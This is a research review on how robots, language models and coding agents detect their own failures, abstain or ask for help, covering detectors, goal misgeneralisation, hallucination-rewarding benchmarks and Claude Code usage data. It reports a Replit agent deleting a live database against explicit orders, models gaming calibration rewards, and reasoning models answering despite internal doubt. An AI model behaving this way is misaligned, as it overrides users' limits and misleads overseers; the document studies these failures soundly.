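FAIL-Detect had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 50%. If a robot succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, a detector that caught 75% of failures and flagged 25% of successes would raise about 8 correct alarms and 23 false ones.

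False alarms became much more common when conditions changed. With a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds based on familiar conditions sometimes led the detector to flag nearly every success as a failure. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky. Thresholds based on successful attempts in the new setting worked better, but a robot new to that setting has no such attempts to use. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust.

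### Detectors for robots that do many tasks

A vision-language-action model is a single policy that follows written instructions for many tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed 80 to 90% of the time on tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60% of the time on new ones. Collecting failures for every new task would be impractical, so SAFE looks for signs of failure that different tasks share.

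It reads the numbers in the model's last layer before they become movements. When the researchers plotted these features, failing attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region. SAFE trains a small network to recognise that region from attempts marked only as successes or failures, without the moment when things went wrong. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision. The table gives average AUROC figures in simulation:

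| Score | Tasks used to train the detector | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-probability measure of the model's confidence | 56% | 62% |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 81% | 78% |

The confidence measure applies to only two of the four combinations of model and simulator, so its averages are not strictly comparable. Even so, the model's confidence in its own movements was a poor predictor of whether it would succeed.

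In one of the two simulators, the policies had already been trained on the benchmark, so the "other tasks" were new mainly to the detector. A tougher test used a real robot arm on 13 tasks, with no further training of the policy. SAFE's simpler version again did best on the three tasks left out of the detector's training.

It is less clear how early SAFE raises its alarms. Its developers report that some may come before the failure, but their real-robot examples show alarms after the robot froze or an object slipped from its grip. *ActProbe* (2026) argues that SAFE cannot detect a failure until it happens. Using only the planned movements, *ActProbe* reports earlier warnings and an AUROC lead of nine points on new tasks. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the outcome of each proposed movement and estimates the risk before the robot moves.

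Early alarms are hard to judge because an alarm raised before a failure begins may be a good forecast, or a false alarm in an attempt that happened to fail later. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 29 to 38% of one monitor's alarms in two simulated test suites came before the recorded start of the failure, compared with 7 to 21% for another. The paper also shows that detectors can score higher in simulation than on a real robot. Every monitor reached an AUROC of 100% on one simulated suite, while the best on a real robot reached 84%, with a confidence interval from 64 to 100%.

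Even when an alarm comes in time, the helper may not know what is wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a method meant to identify the type of failure as well as predict it. On real-robot tasks used in training, the method identified the type correctly 54 to 57% of the time. On new real-robot tasks, its accuracy was only 13 to 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

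SAFE also depends on the features of the policy it monitors, so it cannot detect anything the policy fails to represent. *RoboMonitor* (2026) avoids this dependence by using only the instruction and the camera input.

### When the goal itself is wrong

In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can also remain competent but move smoothly and confidently towards a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

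Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right.

The agent could ask an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels, to choose its next move. Trinh and colleagues first let it ask whenever it was unsure which move to make. This improved its results, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking just as often but at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the requests came early enough to help.

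In every training level, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. An agent that has learned to run right is confident when it passes a coin because, given that goal, the decision is easy. Its confidence measures how clearly one move serves the goal it has learned, not whether that goal is correct. Training several agents and checking whether they disagree may not help, since all of them might have learned to run right.

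Monitoring the agent's internal features may not help either. An agent that never needed to detect the coin may compute almost the same features with and without it, just as the classifier's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. A detector that reads only those features would then have little information to tell the two situations apart. Trinh and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained two help-seeking rules directly on the test levels, which a real system could not do. The rule that received the whole image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the agent's features asked more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges, where a wrong jump would carry the agent over a coin.

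But using the image is not enough by itself. An anomaly detector trained on images from ordinary levels did barely better than the confidence scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

The same problem can arise when an agent follows a misleading partner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the places in the worst order. Following the new partner is no harder, so the agent has no obvious reason to be uncertain.

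Better training might prevent some of these failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary that keeps choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In CoinRun, these would include levels with the coin in the middle, if the designer's level generator can produce them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses more than 100 training procedures and 250 test environments to try to predict how an agent will behave in new environments from how it was trained.

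### Learning when to hand over control

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a broader test called YRC-Bench, in which a novice must also decide when to take control back from the expert. The novice masters its training tasks alone, then meets changed tasks and the expert for the first time in the test. At each step $t$, the score is

$$r_t=R_t-\alpha\bar R$$

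where $R_t$ is the reward from the task, $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is the price of help. The second term applies only while the expert is in control. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, then $\bar R$ is 0.2, and with $\alpha=0.5$ each step of help takes away 0.1 points.

The novice has no expert to practise with, so Danesh and colleagues train a weaker agent on only a few tasks and let it ask the novice for help, putting the novice in the expert's place. They then keep the help-seeking rule that works best for this pair. The method assumes that the weaker agent struggles with ordinary tasks in much the same way as the novice will struggle with changed ones.

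Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways of learning when to ask for help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a rule trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. They attribute the gap mainly to the simplicity of the rules they tried, not to how they chose among those rules.

### Turning answers into training data

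A robot can also learn from the help it gets. In DAgger, an early method, an expert gives the right action for situations the robot has reached by itself, and the robot retrains on those corrections. Labelling every situation takes a lot of work, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, so newer methods collect fewer corrections. In human-gated methods, a person watches the robot and steps in, while in robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to ask for help.

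*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) is a robot-gated method that requests help based on how novel and how risky a situation is, and keeps requests to a target rate. For example, a team that can help on 5% of steps could set the threshold at the score that 5% of recent steps exceeded. This limits the helper's workload, but the target rate may not match how often the robot needs help, which could be 1% of steps one day and 20% the next.

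A threshold can also become outdated as the robot learns. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found in a driving simulator that uncertainty scores did not match when people would have stepped in, and instead trained the robot to imitate people's decisions to intervene. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a separate model that estimates progress on the task and calls a person when progress goes wrong. This model stays the same while the robot learns. In simulation, the robot's unaided success rate rose over three rounds of corrections.

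Robot-gated methods collect corrections only where the robot asks for help. The confident CoinRun agent would get most of its corrections at the right-hand wall and few at the coin, where it makes its mistake. A person who watched throughout could correct that mistake, but would have to stay attentive for long periods in which little happens.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

In CoinRun, the expert's move arrives in the same step as the request, so the game never continues while the agent waits. Real helpers need time to understand the scene. Detection also takes time. When Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel, its video model took 14 seconds on average to return a result. They consider this acceptable for a robot that has stalled, but it would be far too slow for one about to knock over a pan.

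These experiments also give each robot a helper who is always available. YRC-Bench penalises requests for help, but the penalty does not rise when other robots are asking. Suppose kitchen robots ask for help in 67% of tasks, as KnowNo did, each task takes two minutes and each answer takes 20 seconds. Ten robots would then keep one helper continuously busy, and when requests arrived together, some would have to wait.

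Waiting for help may be safer in the laboratory than elsewhere. A robot can safely leave bowls on the counter until someone says which one to heat, or leave a towel half-folded. But a robot that is holding a hot pan or helping someone out of bed cannot simply freeze. Like a car on a freeway, it needs a safe way to stop before it asks for help.

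## Language models and software agents that abstain or ask

A robot may have to put down a hot pan before it can wait for help, but a language model can just decline to answer. Researchers call this abstaining, which includes replying "I don't know", pointing out a mistake in the question and asking for missing details. A software agent, which is a language model that can run programs, edit files and send messages, can also stop and ask its user. Models and agents both need some sign that their next answer or action may be wrong.

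### Familiar questions with unknown answers

Measuring how unfamiliar an input is helps little with language models, because they train on so much of the internet that almost any question resembles something in their training data. This resemblance is also a poor guide to whether a model can answer. A question about Einstein's birthday has the same form as one about an obscure researcher's, but the training data may contain Einstein's birthday thousands of times and the researcher's once or never.

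Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, which are examples of hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods.

They also derive a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The limit builds on Alan Turing's estimate of the chance of encountering something new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

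The limit holds for calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so the limit does not make hallucination inevitable.

### Signals from the model itself

Researchers therefore look for uncertainty in the model instead of strangeness in the question. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these probabilities predict correct answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. This is discouraging because that option is the closest a multiple-choice test comes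 to abstention.

Token probabilities are harder to use for free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in ways that have different probabilities, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues therefore showed the model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". Answers with a probability above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. The method worked best when the prompt included worked examples and, for short answers, several of the model's other attempts at the same question.

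Agreement among repeated answers is another signal. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0.33 if nine of ten answers agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. The method needs several answers to each question, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake, such as a common misconception.

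Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. For each training question, they collected 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. The table shows the AUROC, a measure of how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it could answer from those it could not. The second predictor was trained on the first four tasks, and neither predictor was trained on the last.

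| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Completing a passage | 61% | 85% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| Mathematical word problems | 62% | 75% |

The predictions carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were often poorly calibrated. On passage completion, the predictor trained on trivia gave low scores to almost everything. Its average squared error was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always predicting 50%. So this kind of predictor, too, can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

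The predictor's estimates rose when the prompt contained relevant evidence. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it estimated an 18% chance of a correct answer, or 78% with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt. But incorrect hints for mathematics problems also raised its estimates somewhat, so an agent that reads a misleading document might wrongly become more confident.

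This predictor resembles a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, although Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with it. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals.

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows an answer is to ask it, but its replies can be inconsistent. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named a brown, fibrous type of coal when asked directly, but said it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it admitted that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer when the question began with those words. Further training made the replies more consistent in both examples.

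Training after pretraining can also make a model's confidence a less reliable signal. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, so its effects depend on which outputs count as good.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

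Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for much of language models' tendency to guess rather than abstain. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and can't lose one, so guessing is the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were scored this way. Companies use such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so a model that guesses has an advantage over an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

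They propose to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $L$ points and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p-(1-p)L$$

points from answering. This is above zero when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence $t$, the test sets $t=L/(1+L)$, which gives

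$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t=0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but by its own formula that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) This is the same as the earlier rule for deciding when to ask for help, except that the model abstains instead of asking.

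Two OpenAI models show how much the penalty matters. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything, while the small version of GPT-5 often abstained. The scores below are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
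| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on ordinary accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors as the other model. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a model that never answered would score higher than both, but neither model was told about a penalty.

The scoring rule should therefore be stated in the question, an approach that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call an open rubric in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*. When the instructions explained how errors and abstentions would be scored, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. On the ordinary test, GPT-5-mini had abstained on some questions it could answer.

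They also tested a simple way to reduce errors by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A company that used this method would therefore rank lower on accuracy, even if its users were better off.

### Doubts about the remedy

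Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer helps only if the model acts on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty on several benchmarks and recorded the models' stated confidence. Confidence stayed almost the same as penalties rose, as it should, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. But the models failed to abstain when their own confidence meant they should. With a penalty of 10, for example, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, so a model that states 60% confidence should abstain.

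GPT-5-mini's improvement shows that a model can partly adjust to the rules. Guessing when errors carry no penalty may be easier to learn than matching abstention to a particular penalty. Telling a model the payoffs without otherwise changing it, as *I-CALM* (2026) does, is therefore unlikely to be enough for every model.

Training can target the problem more directly, and there is evidence that rewards matter. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning often worsen calibration and increase wrong answers in other areas. Its alternative has the model state a confidence $q$ along with each answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

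$$c-(q-c)^2$$

A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one stated with 30% confidence scores −0.09. A model that is right with probability $p$ gets its highest average score, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q=p$.

Without the first term, the reward would be only $-(q-c)^2$, and a model could get a perfect score every time by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) observed similar gaming in practice. Under some reward schemes, models abstained, which counted as a wrong answer in those experiments, so that their low confidence would be correct. These models would have rated highly on calibration alone.

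A fixed penalty also trains a model for a single level of caution, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. Someone inventing quiz questions may accept an answer that is 50% likely to be right, while a nurse checking a dose may want 99%. The paper's method trains models to follow a confidence target stated in advance. Kalai and colleagues likewise want tests to use several thresholds, because no single penalty reflects the harm of errors in every use.

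People rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in ordinary conversation, and a model could learn to abstain only when it recognises a stated scoring rule. A test that leaves the penalty unstated measures the behaviour users are likely to encounter. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that search documents before answering, and applied a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer without telling the products. This penalty is equivalent to requiring 80% confidence before answering. Tests with and without a stated penalty both seem necessary, since a model may follow instructions about the penalty well but have a poor default, or the reverse.

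*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that changing how benchmarks are graded would mainly affect which models companies select. It would affect training only where a benchmark also supplies training data, so developers would still have to train models to be honest about what they don't know.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions leave out information that a model needs to answer them, however much it knows about the subject. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so the model has to ask.

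The benchmark contains answerable questions and over 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, lack necessary facts or leave the user's intention unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting the background from ordinary problems and keeping only the final question. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

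One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. On one set of questions with no known answer, models abstained almost perfectly, but on medical cases with missing details, some models almost never abstained. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. For example, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average abstention rates.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training improved accuracy on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Random mistakes by the judging model are unlikely to explain the drop, since they would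 tend to shrink a difference between two models. However, the judge might systematically misread one model's style of answer.

Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length raised its accuracy but did not improve abstention, and on one set of mathematics problems abstention got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers weaken abstention. They saw a similar decline across successive training stages of another model, whose last stage rewarded answers that a program could check.

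Both reasoning and ordinary models did better with a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that listed situations in which they should not give a definite answer. The prompt caused few needless abstentions. These results suggest that some of the models could recognise more unanswerable questions than they normally flagged.

These models are now old, and results for newer ones are harder to compare. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a record accuracy of 57% in April 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, but its hallucination rate was 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it abstained on. If partly correct answers are ignored, the model answered 57 of every 100 questions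 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and abstained on about 6. When it answered, it was right about 61% of the time.

If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, GPT-5.5 would score about −54 per 100 questions. A less knowledgeable model that got 40 right, got 5 wrong and abstained on 55 would score 25. GPT-5.5's result shows that a model can set an accuracy record and still seldom abstain. But the result comes from a single test that didn't state this penalty, so it doesn't establish how the model would behave if asked to be cautious.

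### Agents that have to predict their own success

A question takes seconds to answer, but an agent may work for an hour on a task before it finds out that it can't finish. Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested whether models can predict their own success at tasks. Every model they tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they progressed, even though the accumulating evidence should have helped them. After failing, only some models made better decisions about which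 tasks to attempt.

An agent must also notice when its instructions are incomplete. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents vague versions of real bug reports and a simulated user who had the full details. The agents' main weakness was deciding when to ask, because they had difficulty telling vague reports from complete ones. When they did interact with the user, they got useful information and fixed more bugs.

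Choosing a useful question is a separate skill from solving a problem. *QuestBench* (Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, 2025) tests models on problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. Models often failed to identify the right question even when they could solve the problem with that fact supplied. Training an agent to solve more problems may therefore not teach it to find what is missing.

### How often Claude Code asks

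Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

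Anthropic also had Claude, its language model, classify the reasons for a sample of pauses and interruptions on tasks of all kinds. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
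| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Not all of these stops reflect uncertainty, since an agent may know exactly what to do but lack the password to do it. Among the interruptions, those that supply missing context or corrections are the closest measure of misses. If they made up the same 32% of interruptions on the most complex tasks, they would account for about 2.3% of turns in those tasks. This estimate includes only problems that users noticed while the agent was still working.

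The more serious gap in the data is in turns without a question or an interruption, which make up about three-quarters of turns on the most complex tasks. Some may contain errors that people found only later or never found. An agent that asks at the right moments would produce the same statistics as one that asks equally often but at random. Researchers could tell them apart only by reviewing uninterrupted turns, and Anthropic says its privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

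Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that its planning mode may affect how often it asks. The figures come from one company's product, used almost entirely for programming, where people can test the results before relying on them. Still, they show that a widely used agent asks for help, and asks more often on harder work, which is some evidence that it detects difficulty.

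Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code requires approval for each action. New users switched to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. Some users may also have become tired of approving harmless actions, but the data do not distinguish the two explanations.

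Agents are harder to watch as their turns get longer. Most turns last less than a minute, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If an agent asks a question two minutes into a 45-minute task and the user returns only at the end, the answer comes 43 minutes after the question. The agent could avoid this delay by asking everything at the start, but some questions arise only during the work.

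### Knowing and not saying

A system may detect a problem and still fail to report it. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models often expressed doubt about a question in their written reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A better uncertainty signal would add little in such cases. Developers have to train the model to use the signal it has, or build a monitor that reads the signal and raises the alarm.

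Reading the model's written reasoning is the easier of the two methods to build. But *AbstentionBench* found that counting the doubts in that reasoning also produced more false alarms, especially for a model trained to question itself at length. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" are little help in detecting errors if the model also writes them before every correct answer.

An agent may exceed its authority without any uncertainty that would prompt it to ask for help. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives, although its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no further changes without permission. An agent can be correctly 99% sure that a deletion command will work even when the user has clearly forbidden it, because confidence about the outcome doesn't measure whether the action is allowed.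 The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin was similarly confident while doing the wrong thing.

Protection against this has to depend on what the action does, not on how confident the agent is. The software around the agent can withhold the password to a live database, or require a person's approval for every deletion. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8% were labelled irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for those alone would interrupt about 1 action in 125. But Claude classified the actions with limited context, and a filter that mistakes an irreversible action for a harmless one would let it through without approval.
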